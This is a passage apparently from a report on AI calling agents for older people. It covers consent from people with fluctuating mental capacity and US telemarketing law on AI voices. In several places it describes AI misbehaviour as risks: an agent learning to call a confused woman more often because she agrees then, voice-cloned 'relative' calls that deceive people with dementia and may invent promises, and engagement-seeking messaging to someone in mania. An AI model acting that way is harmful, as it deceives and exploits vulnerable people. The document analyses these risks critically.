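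After four weeks the agent asks the questions again, because by then he knows what the calls are like. Half of the participants in Nilgar and colleagues' study wanted a robot to ask again at the moment of sharing, so the agent should also check with him before it passes on anything unusual. Nobody has tested this script. Four questions may be too many for one call, so the agent could leave some for the next and keep those permissions off until then.

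The daughter's app would show what the service will send her but wouldn't list what her father refused. She is free to cancel if she decides that two calls a week without summaries aren't worth paying for, but she can't switch the summaries back on from her account.

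## How can someone whose mental capacity fluctuates consent?

People whose mental capacity comes and goes can agree to an agent's calls while they are clear-headed, provided someone explains what the calls may be like for them at other times. If they later refuse a call while confused, the earlier agreement is a poor reason to keep calling. The usual ways of handling this conflict come from medicine, care homes and dementia research, where a professional normally meets the person. An agent that phones can't see who answers, and it may choose when to ring.

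Suppose Ruth, who is 79 and lives alone, has dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which alertness can change sharply within a day. One morning, when she is clear-headed, her daughter describes a calling service, and Ruth says she would like a call at about eight every evening because the evenings are long. That night she is confused and thinks there are strangers in the kitchen. The phone rings, an unfamiliar voice asks how she is, and she shouts at it to stop. The next morning she remembers none of this and says she is looking forward to the calls.

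### Capacity for one decision at one time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may be able to decide about a phone call but not about selling her house, and she may be able to decide about the call in the morning but not in the evening.

Appelbaum and Grisso's *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) lists four abilities that legal standards use to judge capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if, at the "material time", an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things.

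| Appelbaum and Grisso | The 2005 Act | What Ruth has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand relevant information | Understand it | Grasp that a machine will ring her and who will hear about it |
| (Not listed separately) | Retain it | Keep this in mind long enough to decide |
| Appreciate the situation and its consequences | (Not listed separately) | See that she herself may be frightened by a voice at night |
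| Reason with the information | Use or weigh it | Set the company against the chance of being frightened |
| Communicate a choice | Communicate a decision | Say yes or no, or show it in some other way |

Ruth doesn't have to remember the conversation the next day, because under the Act retaining information for a short time can be enough. But the information she needs includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her decision, and after the first bad evening, one of these is that the calls may frighten her. If her daughter doesn't mention this the next morning, Ruth's renewed agreement is not properly informed.

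The Act also requires others to assume that she has capacity until somebody establishes that she doesn't, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide. Neither an unwise choice nor a diagnosis shows incapacity. Scores on standard memory tests are not enough to show it, according to *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research*. Clinicians can instead use a structured assessment such as *The MacCAT-T* (1997), which examines understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice for one treatment decision.

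### How quickly capacity can change

Up to 90% of people with Lewy body dementia have marked changes in alertness and thinking, according to *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances* (Matterson, Wilson-Menzfeld and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed seven people in north-east England caring for a husband or wife with the disease. One man could be all right in the morning and confused by the afternoon. Others went days without trouble, and carers often didn't know what to expect on a given day. The researchers found no common pattern, so a rule such as "only call before noon" would work for only some people.

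The changes can also be brief. *Characterization of symptoms and determinants of disease burden* reports that, among patients whose carers had noticed signs of fluctuation, episodes lasted less than five minutes in 36% and between five minutes and an hour in 38%. Ruth could therefore become confused during a call, or be confused at eight and clear again by half past.

Attention and memory fluctuate in all forms of dementia, according to *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, though more commonly in dementia with Lewy bodies. In Parkinson's disease, these fluctuations tend to come during "off" periods, when medication is not controlling the symptoms well (*Cognitive disorders in advanced Parkinson's disease* gives a figure of up to 23.1% of patients). For these people, the best time for a call may depend on when they take their medication.

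Delirium is a sudden confusion that an infection, an operation or a new medicine can cause. It usually develops over hours or days and is often worse at night. It can affect people who have never had dementia, so a service may have no warning of it. Someone can also lose capacity for an evening because of alcohol and regain it by morning. Under the 2005 Act, it doesn't matter whether an impairment is permanent or temporary.

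In bipolar disorder, mental capacity fluctuates over weeks. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) cites a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to make treatment decisions. People often regain capacity in about a month. Mania mainly affects insight and appreciation, so someone may speak and reason fluently while failing to see that the risks apply to them. People with mania also need less sleep and constantly seek stimulation. Someone in this state might answer a companion app's messages at three in the morning for a week, and an agent that counts replies as successes would send more.

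### When the agent chooses the moment

A badly confused person often won't manage to start a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, but Ruth only has to pick up the phone when an agent calls her.

If an agent calls a woman with dementia during a bad spell, she may not find the words to refuse or realise that she can hang up. She may also have forgotten that the caller is a machine, even if her daughter explained this clearly that morning. Some people may be confused even when they start the conversation themselves. Amical AI, a Quebec company, offers a phone that people with dementia can pick up to talk to an agent. *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, who sees value in such technology but warns that the agent sounds like a real person.

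ElliQ's code of ethics addresses part of this problem. Under the code, the robot should never pose as a human, and it should remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. It should also limit how often it approaches them in a day. Berlinger and colleagues analysed the company's documents but did not test whether the robot recognises confusion.

An agent that learns from replies may start calling Ruth more when she is confused, if she says yes more often then. The service could call only at times when she has usually been clear-headed, but she asked for evening calls because she is lonely then.

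### Instructions given in advance

Ruth might say in the morning, "If I tell you to stop tonight, ring me anyway. I'll be glad of it later." Psychiatrists call this a self-binding directive. Gergel and Owen describe a man they call P, who has bipolar disorder and has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. When he is well, he asks that compulsory treatment start as soon as the next episode begins, even if he still seems partly in control.

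Gergel and Owen propose a directive that would list P's warning signs, such as fast speech and "bible-bashing". These signs would prompt an assessment of his capacity, and the directive would take effect only if he had lost it. P could change or cancel it whenever he had capacity.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with the disorder and found that 82% favoured these directives and 12% opposed them. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Among opponents, 40% thought that their thinking when unwell was valid. The wider survey, which also included carers, had a response rate under 6%, so people with a strong interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

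P's case is a poor guide to Ruth's. He knows from repeated experience what mania does to him. *Why have I not been told about this?* describes a common objection to advance decisions in dementia, which is that people have never experienced the condition they are deciding about. Ruth has experienced it but doesn't remember, so somebody would have to tell her what happened at night, or play her a recording if she had allowed one. She also has far less at stake, since she loses some company if a chat is refused, whereas P's directive might save his home.

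English law would give Ruth's instruction little force anyway. An advance decision under the 2005 Act can only refuse medical treatment, and it lapses if the person does something clearly inconsistent with it. A written request for phone calls would count as evidence of her wishes, which others should consider when they decide what is best for her. Even in the Netherlands, where the law provides for self-binding directives in psychiatry, Gergel and Owen found that people rarely used them because the safeguards were so complicated.

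An instruction that restricts contact is much easier to defend. If Ruth says "nothing after six", the service can store that as a hard limit, and the worst likely result is that she misses a call she would have enjoyed.

### Whether earlier or present wishes should rule

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier wishes should usually prevail. He called this "precedent autonomy". Gergel and Owen explain it as the idea that preferences people have while autonomous outweigh those they have when they are not.

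Dworkin distinguished between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or being free of pain. Critical interests concern what a person believes makes their life good as a whole. His best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy. Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. He thought that others should respect it, even though she now enjoys her life, because it expressed her critical interests.

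Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, disagreed in a 1995 essay. She argued that people who sign such documents can't know what life with dementia will be like for them, and that what matters to them may change. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about their lives forming a coherent whole. In her view, Margo's present interests deserve more weight.

Either argument would probably let Ruth stop the evening call. Dresser's gives weight to her fear, and Dworkin's protects convictions about how her life should go, which a wish for a daily chat hardly is. Suppose instead that Ruth has always said she never wants a machine to keep her company, but she is delighted when it rings at eight. Dworkin's argument would then favour her earlier refusal, while Dresser's would favour her pleasure. Which should prevail depends largely on why she is delighted. If she takes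 the voice for an old friend, her pleasure depends on the mistake she wanted to avoid, and the refusal has the stronger claim. If she knows it is a machine and likes it anyway, she may have changed her mind.

Unlike Margo, who will not regain her earlier abilities, Ruth may be thinking clearly again by breakfast. The service therefore rarely has to choose between her wishes when confused and her wishes when clear. It can end the call and leave the decision about future calls until morning.

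### Help with the decision

In supported decision-making, somebody helps the person understand and choose but doesn't choose for them. A friend might sit with Ruth in the morning, play her a sample of the voice, describe what happened the night before, and leave a card by the phone that reads "The eight o'clock caller is a computer. You can hang up." Ruth might then decide to try calls at five, or ask for a person to ring instead.

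This is the best way to get her initial agreement, and it fits the Act's duty to help people decide. But the friend has gone home by eight, when Ruth needs help most, and Ruth may not read the card or believe it. The agent can't take over the friend's role, because the agent belongs to the company whose calls Ruth is deciding about.

A helper can also steer Ruth. If her daughter is helping her and wants the evening reports, the daughter may describe the calls more favorably than the bad night justifies. Ruth would do better with a helper who doesn't receive the reports.

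### A legally appointed decision-maker

While she has capacity, Ruth could give her daughter a lasting power of attorney. Under the 2005 Act, her daughter could then make decisions about Ruth's personal welfare only when Ruth lacked capacity for the decision or her daughter reasonably believed she did. If the calls count as a welfare matter, her daughter would have no authority over them at ten in the morning, when Ruth has capacity, but might at eight in the evening, when Ruth may lack it.

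Ruth's daughter would then have to act in Ruth's best interests. That includes considering Ruth's past and present wishes, whether a less restrictive option would work, and whether and when Ruth is likely to regain capacity. Ruth will probably be able to decide the next day, so her daughter should normally let the call end if Ruth is afraid and ask her then. A court-appointed deputy works under similar limits.

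Authority that comes and goes within a day is hard for everyone to work with, so English judges have sometimes taken a "longitudinal view" instead. The Law Gazette describes a 2019 case about PWK, a man who could manage his affairs only at times. The judge called managing one's affairs "an ongoing act" whose demands may be unpredictable and occasionally urgent, and was not satisfied that PWK had capacity for it. In a later case, discussed in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity*, Mrs Justice Lieven said she had to choose between this approach and a different line of decisions. Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating Capacity, the "longitudinal approach" and practical dilemmas* asks whether the approach is consistent with the Mental Capacity Act, which tests capacity at the material time.

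If a court took the longitudinal view of Ruth's calls, it might treat a year of them as one continuing matter that she can't manage. Her daughter would then take over a decision that Ruth can make herself most mornings. That may be justified for a bank account, where a bill or a fraud needs prompt attention, but a chat can usually wait until Ruth can decide.

Formal authority doesn't make a relative a better judge of what someone wants, either. The mothers and children Berridge and Wetle interviewed often disagreed about monitoring, and a power of attorney would not have changed what the children believed. A service that accepts a daughter's instructions at any hour because she has uploaded a power of attorney would also give her more authority than the law does.

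### Asking again and accepting every refusal

Some people with dementia agree to take part in a study and are upset by it a few days later. Jan Dewing, a British nursing researcher, developed a method called process consent for such cases. Researchers first learn how a person usually shows contentment or distress. They seek the person's agreement at the outset, keep checking for it during each visit, and stop if the person seems uneasy. The method relies on assent and dissent, which are signs of agreement or refusal from someone who may not have the capacity to give legally valid consent.

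In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave such signs new legal weight in a case about people living in care. The court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that people who lack legal capacity to decide where they live can still give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement. They need only a basic awareness of their living arrangements and the ability to show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about their feelings. The ruling concerns the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, so it doesn't settle who may phone Ruth. But its reasoning suggests that her shout should count even if she fails the Act's test at that moment.

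The ruling also shows how assent can work against someone, because a person who seems content is less likely to count as deprived of liberty and may then lose the independent checks that come with that status. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, describe how the court reconsidered the case of MEG, who lived in a small residential home. She took tranquillisers, had outbursts and was sometimes physically restrained, yet the court thought she was happy enough there to have consented. Three charities had argued that people can't validly consent to care arrangements if they lack the capacity to decide about them.

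A calling service should therefore treat assent and dissent differently. If Ruth refuses at night, the refusal should take effect at once, whether or not she has capacity. If she says yes at night, she may continue the chat, but the service shouldn't record her yes as permission for anything new, such as more calls or a summary for her daughter.

The agent would tell Ruth that it is a computer and that it is ending the call, then hang up. It would not ring again that night. Evening calls would resume only after somebody she trusts had told her about the incident during a clear period and she had asked for the calls again. If she was frightened a second time, the service would stop evening calls altogether and offer another time of day.

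Under this rule, Ruth may lose calls that would have comforted her on most evenings because of two bad ones. The rule also depends on recognising dissent, which is harder when she goes quiet than when she shouts. In *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research*, one researcher called it "very hard" to judge capacity from short contacts by phone or video. Others said they needed time to learn how a person normally shows a decision. An agent may speak to Ruth every day for a year and so have plenty of examples to learn from, but it hears only her voice and misses a frightened glance at the kitchen door.

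Someone should find out if she cancels certain calls, such as a reminder to take a medicine that is dangerous to miss. Even on these calls, the agent can stop talking when she objects. It can then pass the concern to a person if the escalation rule she agreed to allows that.

### Estimating capacity from a voice

An agent could also try to detect confusion in Ruth's speech and end the call before she has to object. This is plausible because *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies*, an expert consensus report, describes incoherent speech as one sign of fluctuation. The report also suggests that repeated computer tests of attention can record changes without relying on what carers notice.

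Software can find signs of dementia in recordings. In the ADReSS Challenge, a 2020 research competition, teams tried to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by how they described a picture. The best system classified 43 of 48 people correctly, or about 90%, where guessing would have got half right. But the challenge tested diagnosis, and Ruth already has a diagnosis. The agent would need to know whether she can still make a decision she could make an hour ago, and the ADReSS results don't show how accurately software could judge that.

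Capacity also depends on what a person understands and can weigh, which may not be clear from how they speak. A person in mania may speak quickly and articulately without appreciating the risks, and someone who has had a stroke may speak haltingly but understand everything. A clinician using the MacCAT-T asks about the decision itself, while software that analyzes pauses and word choice can only infer capacity indirectly.

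Scott and Ruck Keene (2021), in *Fluctuating Capacity in Context*, describe two errors that professionals can make. They may accept a refusal of help from someone they wrongly believe has capacity, and leave that person to come to harm, or they may override a valid refusal from someone they wrongly believe lacks capacity. Scott and Ruck Keene add in a footnote that a person without capacity may go along with whatever the professional proposes. This is probably the most important problem for check-in calls, because a friendly yes gives nobody a reason to check the person's capacity.

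Even a good detector would make many such errors. Suppose one detects 90% of Ruth's confused evenings and wrongly flags 10% of her clear ones. The table shows the results over 100 evenings if she was rarely confused and if she was usually confused.

| | Confused on 20 evenings | Confused on 80 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Confused and flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Confused but not flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Clear but flagged | 8 | 2 |
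| Clear and not flagged | 72 | 18 |
| Chance she is confused when not flagged | 2 in 74, or 3% | 8 in 26, or 31% |

Now suppose the agent asks Ruth for permission to send her daughter summaries, and Ruth says yes. Accepting that yes when she is confused does 10 points of harm, because private information may go out against her real wishes. Putting off a valid yes until morning does 1 point of harm. If q is the probability that she is confused, the expected harm is 10q from accepting and 1 − q from waiting. The agent should accept only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

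An unflagged yes passes this test if the person is confused on 20 evenings but fails if they are confused on 80, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases. The detector therefore gives the least reassurance about people who are often confused, whose families would most want it. Since waiting until morning causes little inconvenience, the service could stop accepting new permissions in the evening, and then it wouldn't need the detector for this purpose.

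A detector could do more good if it was allowed only to reduce contact. If it wrongly flags Ruth as confused, she loses a chat, and if it misses her confusion, she can still refuse. Using it to justify ignoring a refusal would be much more dangerous. In the first column, 8 of the 26 flags are wrong, so nearly a third of the objections an agent dismissed on this basis would be ones she made while capable, assuming she objected equally often in both states.

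Even the cautious use raises privacy objections. The system would have to analyse everything Ruth says, every day, and would produce a record of when her mind seemed to be failing. Relatives could use that record to challenge her will or to press her to move out of her home. She might accept a reminder call and still not want a nightly assessment of her brain. So the service needs her separate permission for the analysis, given while she is clear-headed, and it should delete the scores after each call unless she wants a doctor to have them.

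Asking a question is less intrusive. The agent could begin, "This is the computer that rings in the evenings. Is it all right to talk?" If Ruth answers as though the agent were her sister, it can correct her once and, if she still seems muddled, say good night. A sensible answer wouldn't show that she could make a larger decision, but the agent would have no reason to ask her to make one.

### Calls in a relative's voice

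Some developers want the agent to sound like someone the person loves. A South Korean app, A.I.ways Call, imitates the voices of family members on calls to people with dementia. It is meant to comfort them and ease the strain on carers, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, which also notes safety concerns. In the cloned-voice pilot by Noufi and Ravi, older people chose the voice they wanted to hear, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to make or even understand that choice.

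The argument for comfort is serious. A woman who phones her son fifteen times a day because she forgets each call may be frightened whenever he doesn't answer, but he has to work and sleep. A familiar voice might calm her when a strange one would alarm her, as one alarmed Ruth. Relatives and care staff already tell small untruths for similar reasons, such as saying that a dead husband is out at the shops, because the truth would bring fresh grief every time. If the woman is calm and nobody has taken anything from her, insisting on accuracy can seem cruel.

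But the woman wants contact with her son, and the calls only make her believe she has it. Most people would mind learning that affectionate calls they had received came from software, and on Dworkin's view that matters even if she never finds out. A carer who tells her something untrue also sees how she reacts and can stop. An app repeats the deception many times a day and may invent things the son never said, such as a promise to visit on Sunday.

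The deception can have practical consequences too. She may tell the supposed son things she would not tell a company. If the calls keep her quiet, the real son may ring less often, and she can't complain because she doesn't know. She will also get used to trusting his voice on the phone. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, guidance for people who work with older adults, warns that criminals clone relatives' voices to ask for urgent payments.

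Telling her that the caller is a machine protects her less when it speaks in Daniel's voice than when it uses an ordinary one. "This is a computer speaking in Daniel's voice" is hard for someone with dementia to understand, and the people who can understand it are the least likely to be deceived. Everything she hears after the warning also contradicts it, because the voice still sounds like Daniel's.

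A recording avoids much of this. If Daniel records "Hello Mum, I'm at work, I'll ring at six", she hears something he said and meant, as long as he does ring at six. An interactive imitation of his voice would be easier to justify if his mother had asked for it while clear-headed, after hearing a sample and learning that she might one day believe it was him. Even then, the service should end the calls if the voice upset her, and it should never use the voice to ask for her permission, because she might say yes to her son when she would refuse a company.

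## What does telemarketing law require of an AI caller?

In the United States, the main law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Congress passed it mainly to curb sales calls, but it also covers calls that sell nothing, such as a daily check-in. With few exceptions, a company may not call someone using an artificial voice unless that person has agreed beforehand. Anyone called without that consent can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call, so a service that calls every day can soon owe one person a large sum.

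The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, writes the detailed rules. It changed some of them in October 2026, and a 2025 Supreme Court decision allows trial courts to disagree with the FCC's reading of the Act.

### What counts as an artificial voice

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", except for emergency calls and calls made with "the prior express consent of the called party", according to its official text on govinfo, the US government's document site. The Act also applies to companies abroad when they call people in the United States.

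On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). A few weeks earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they skip the primary election. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) explains that companies may still use AI voices if they get consent first. The FCC's (2024) headline about making AI-generated voices in robocalls "illegal" therefore overstates the ruling.

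The consent requirement still applies when a person controls the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). In the Tokyo trial described earlier, human operators wrote most of a talking robot's replies. An American company that phoned people this way, with workers typing and software speaking, would still need consent.

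The Act covers artificial voices as well as prerecorded ones, and a synthetic voice is artificial whether or not it can hold a conversation. An operator might argue that the Act doesn't apply because Congress was thinking of recordings in 1991, not of software that listens and answers, but this argument is weak given the Act's wording.

The Act applies only to calls the company starts. ElderDial requires the older person to phone first, so it needs no consent for that conversation and can use it to ask for consent to later calls.

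### Consent for information and for marketing

The FCC's rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under *Delivery restrictions*, set two levels of consent. A call that only gives information or asks how someone is needs "prior express consent", which can be spoken, but a marketing call needs "prior express written consent". The FCC's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012) introduced the written requirement for marketing calls and left companies more flexibility with informational ones.

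For written consent, the person who will receive the calls must sign an agreement that includes their phone number. The agreement must clearly state that they are authorising marketing calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice, and that they don't have to sign to buy anything. An electronic signature is enough where the law recognises it.

A call counts as marketing if it "includes or introduces an advertisement", or if its purpose is to encourage someone to buy or rent something. One sentence can therefore make a whole call marketing. Suppose a service offers free three-minute calls and sells longer ones. If its agent ends a chat about baseball by saying that subscribers can talk for 20 minutes, the call counts as marketing.

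In December 2023, the FCC tried to tighten written consent by requiring separate consent for each seller. The rule was aimed at comparison websites that used a single tick to authorise calls from many companies. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck it down in January 2025, before it took effect, because the FCC had exceeded its powers, so one form can still authorise calls from several companies.

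The rules also depend on the type of phone line. A company may make up to three non-marketing calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent, as long as it stops when asked. The father in the earlier example has a landline, so a service that calls him daily would use up this allowance by the third day. The allowance doesn't cover mobile phones or the phones in care home residents' rooms.

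Every call in an artificial voice must begin by identifying the business responsible for it, and must give a phone number during or after the message. The caller doesn't have to say that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed requiring this disclosure in 2024 and invited comments until October of that year (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to disclose their use of AI when they asked for consent and again on each call, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes First AI-Generated Robocall & Robotext Rules*. In July 2026, the FCC's rules on consent and caller identification still contained no such requirement.

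### Emergencies and health care

A company needs no consent for emergency calls, which the FCC defines as "calls made necessary in any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers". A loose reading could cover almost any call to a frail person living alone, though a call made only because it was scheduled is hard to describe as "made necessary" by anything. A call made because a kitchen sensor has detected no movement fits the definition better. Even then, the person will often turn out to be fine, and the definition doesn't say how likely an emergency has to be.

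The health-care exceptions are more precise but narrower. They allow some calls without consent, and the conditions depend on the line:

| | Home landline | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call | Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and firms working for them | Health-care providers and firms calling on their behalf |
| How often | Once a day, up to three times a week | Once a day, up to three times a week, counting texts |
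| Length | No set limit | Generally one minute or less |
| Subjects | Health-care messages | A fixed list that includes wellness checkups and prescription notifications |
| Number | No special condition | The patient must have provided it, and the call must not cost the patient anything |

A company that sells check-in calls to families isn't a health-care provider just because it asks about sleep, even if its calls sound like "wellness checkups." A hospital could hire the company to call on its behalf, but a daily call would still exceed the weekly limit on either kind of line, and a three-minute chat would be too long for a mobile. The exceptions suit short appointment reminders much better than calls to keep a lonely person company.

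The insurer Anthem asked the FCC for more freedom to make health-related calls without consent. The FCC refused in 2020, confirming that callers must get consent before they dial and cannot simply let people opt out afterwards (National Law Review, *FCC Affirms that Health Plans and Providers Cannot Offer Post-Call Opt-Out*). This is a problem for any service that plans to phone an older person first and let them cancel if they don't like it.

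### What unlawful calls cost

The Act lets people sue for their actual losses or for $500 per violation, whichever is more. If the company broke the law willfully or knowingly, the court can triple the award to $1,500. For 30 unlawful daily calls to a mobile phone, the total is:

30 × $500 = $15,000, or up to 30 × $1,500 = $45,000

On a landline, the first three calls may fall within the allowance. The service would owe between $13,500 and $40,500 for the other 27. A service that made five unlawful calls a day to a mobile would owe between $75,000 and $225,000 after a month. Even the lowest of these sums is far more than the roughly $30 a month a family might pay for the calls.

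The company generally has to prove that it had consent, so a record of what the father agreed to, and when, would help it in court. A box ticked by his daughter would be much weaker evidence. But the right to sue belongs to the father, who may not know he has it or may be reluctant to take a company to court over a present from his daughter. The Act is therefore a bigger threat to a company that calls thousands of people, who can sue together in a class action, than to one that annoys a single family.

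### Stopping the calls

Rules the FCC adopted in 2024 allowed people to withdraw consent by "any reasonable method" and gave companies up to ten business days to comply. A provision known as "revoke all" would treat a refusal of one kind of automated call as a refusal of every kind that needs consent. In January 2026 the FCC postponed this provision for a second time, until 31 January 2027.

The FCC then replaced the provision in an order released on 1 October 2026 that takes effect on 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. Under the order, if someone refuses an informational call, the company need only stop that category of call. It may also choose which methods of withdrawing consent to accept and ignore all others, provided it clearly discloses the accepted methods on the call or in the text. The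 options are a spoken or keypad opt-out during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, and a website or phone number. Companies that don't choose must still accept any reasonable method.

Suppose the father agreed to check-in calls, and the operator accepts cancellations only through its website. If he tells the agent "please don't ring me again", the operator doesn't have to treat this as a withdrawal of consent, even if its software interpreted the request correctly. Before the change, his request would almost certainly have counted. If he cancels the check-ins through the website, the operator might still phone him with medication reminders, which it could call a separate category.

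People can get out of a sales call more easily than a check-in call they have agreed to. Marketing calls in an artificial voice must offer a spoken or keypad opt-out almost at once. If the person uses it, the system must end the call and add their number to the company's do-not-call list, which stops all marketing calls from that company. Companies must also offer this kind of opt-out on informational calls they make to a landline without consent, but not on check-in calls the person has agreed to.

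The FCC gave its reasons for narrowing the "revoke all" provision in a September draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Under the provision, a customer who stopped payment reminders from a bank would also have stopped its fraud alerts, perhaps without realising it. The draft cites a survey in which 62% of respondents worried about losing such messages. No commenter opposed the narrowing, though some, including the National Consumer Law Center, wanted companies to offer a way to stop everything at once. The FCC left that question for a further round of comments, which closes on 28 December.

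Companies still have ten business days, or two weeks, to act on a valid request. In that time, someone who cancels a daily service could get 14 more calls, or 70 on a plan with five calls a day. The FCC has asked whether to shorten the limit to seven business days. Even that seems longer than necessary for a company whose software places and cancels calls automatically.

### How far courts must follow the Commission

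Until recently, many trial courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the Act as binding. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about advertising by fax. McLaughlin had sued on behalf of a group of fax recipients, but the lower courts followed an FCC ruling about online fax services that undermined the group's case. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that trial courts must interpret the Act for themselves. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they should give the agency's view "appropriate respect", as quoted in Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that people who passed up the chance to challenge an FCC decision early should not be able to contest it in a later lawsuit.

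After this decision, some of the rules on AI calls are more likely to survive a legal challenge than others. The 2024 ruling on AI voices will probably survive, because a court could independently conclude that a synthetic voice is artificial. The health-care exceptions are also fairly secure, because the Act lets the FCC create exceptions. The written-consent rule is more vulnerable, because the Act requires "prior express consent" without mentioning writing.

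One appeals court has rejected the written-consent rule. Radley Bradford gave Sovereign Pest Control his mobile number on a service agreement. The company made prerecorded calls reminding him to book renewal inspections, and he booked four times, according to Olshan's *In the Fifth Circuit, Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as "express consent"*. He later sued because he had never consented to such calls in writing. On 25 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against him. It held that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows spoken or written consent for any prerecorded call, marketing or not, and that he had consented by giving his number.

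The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026) notes. Elsewhere, a company that relies on spoken consent for marketing runs the risk that courts will disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

Companies can't assume that courts will always side with them against the FCC, though. The Act doesn't specify how people withdraw consent, so a court could decide that a clear spoken refusal is enough, even if the company has chosen another method. An operator that ignored the father's "please don't ring me again" could then lose a lawsuit even though it followed the new rule.

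### Four kinds of contact

The table applies these rules to four kinds of contact that a company might make with the father.

| Contact | What the company probably needs | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A daily well-being call that his daughter bought | His consent, spoken or written, apart from the landline allowance | Whether she can pass on his consent |
| The same call ending with a sales offer | His signed consent, or spoken consent in the three Fifth Circuit states | Whether other courts will accept spoken consent |
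| An insurer's daily medication reminder | His consent, because the reminders exceed three a week | Whether giving the insurer his number is enough |
| A push notification from a companion app | Nothing under the TCPA | Whether the result changes if the character texts or phones |

The well-being call could count as marketing even without an offer, because the FCC's definition depends on the caller's purpose. If an operator gives free calls mainly to turn recipients into subscribers, a court might decide that even the first call encourages a purchase. The operator would reply that the call has value in itself and that most businesses hope to please their customers. The outcome could depend on internal documents about converting free users.

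How often the insurer calls matters a great deal. It could send three reminders a week to the father's landline without consent. The exception for mobiles covers health-care providers, and an insurer isn't obviously one unless it calls on behalf of his doctor or pharmacist. The father may have consented if he gave the insurer his number himself, as Bradford did, but that argument is much weaker if his daughter filled in the form.

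The TCPA probably doesn't apply to push notifications, because they go over the internet to an app and aren't calls to a phone number, although consumer and chatbot laws may apply. It is less clear whether the TCPA covers texts. The FCC counts texts as calls, but courts are starting to question this, according to GALA's *FCC Delays Revoke All Consent Rule for Robocalls and Text Messages*. Even if a text is a call, it has no voice, so the consent rule for informational texts applies only to those sent with equipment that can generate phone numbers randomly or in sequence. An app doesn't need such equipment to text its own users.

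A company needs consent before its AI character phones a mobile and says "I've missed you." Without consent, the call could cost the company $500, but sending the same words as a notification could be lawful, even though a user might find both equally intrusive.

### Whether a relative can pass on consent

The Act requires the consent of the "called party" but doesn't define the term. In 2015 the FCC interpreted it to include both the subscriber to a phone line and the person who normally uses it. If the father's mobile is on his daughter's family plan, she could argue that she is the subscriber and can consent to the calls. Her argument would fit the wording, but it would let the company phone a man who hasn't agreed to be called, and a court might well reject it.

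If the phone line is in the father's own name, his daughter can at most pass on his answer. The FCC allowed something similar in 2014 for GroupMe, a group-texting service whose users enter their friends' numbers. It accepted that one person can convey another's consent, but only if the other person has given it, and it left the company liable if they haven't. By that reasoning, a daughter passes on valid consent if she asks her father and reports his yes, but not if she ticks a box without asking him. Clauses like Tendwell's, in which the buyer declares that a parent has agreed, may help the company recover money from the daughter, but they would not create the father's consent.

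The FCC made one exception for people who can't decide for themselves. Its 2015 ruling lets a third party consent to health-care calls for someone who is medically incapacitated, but that consent lapses when the person recovers. This would work for a patient who is unconscious for a week, but Ruth's dementia makes her confused on some evenings, so her daughter's consent might lapse every morning. The exception also covers only calls subject to HIPAA, and calls from a companionship service usually aren't.

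The October 2026 order lets banks send fraud alerts to numbers supplied by relatives who are authorised on the account. Banks don't need consent for these alerts, so the order is not a precedent for letting a relative consent to check-in calls on someone else's behalf.

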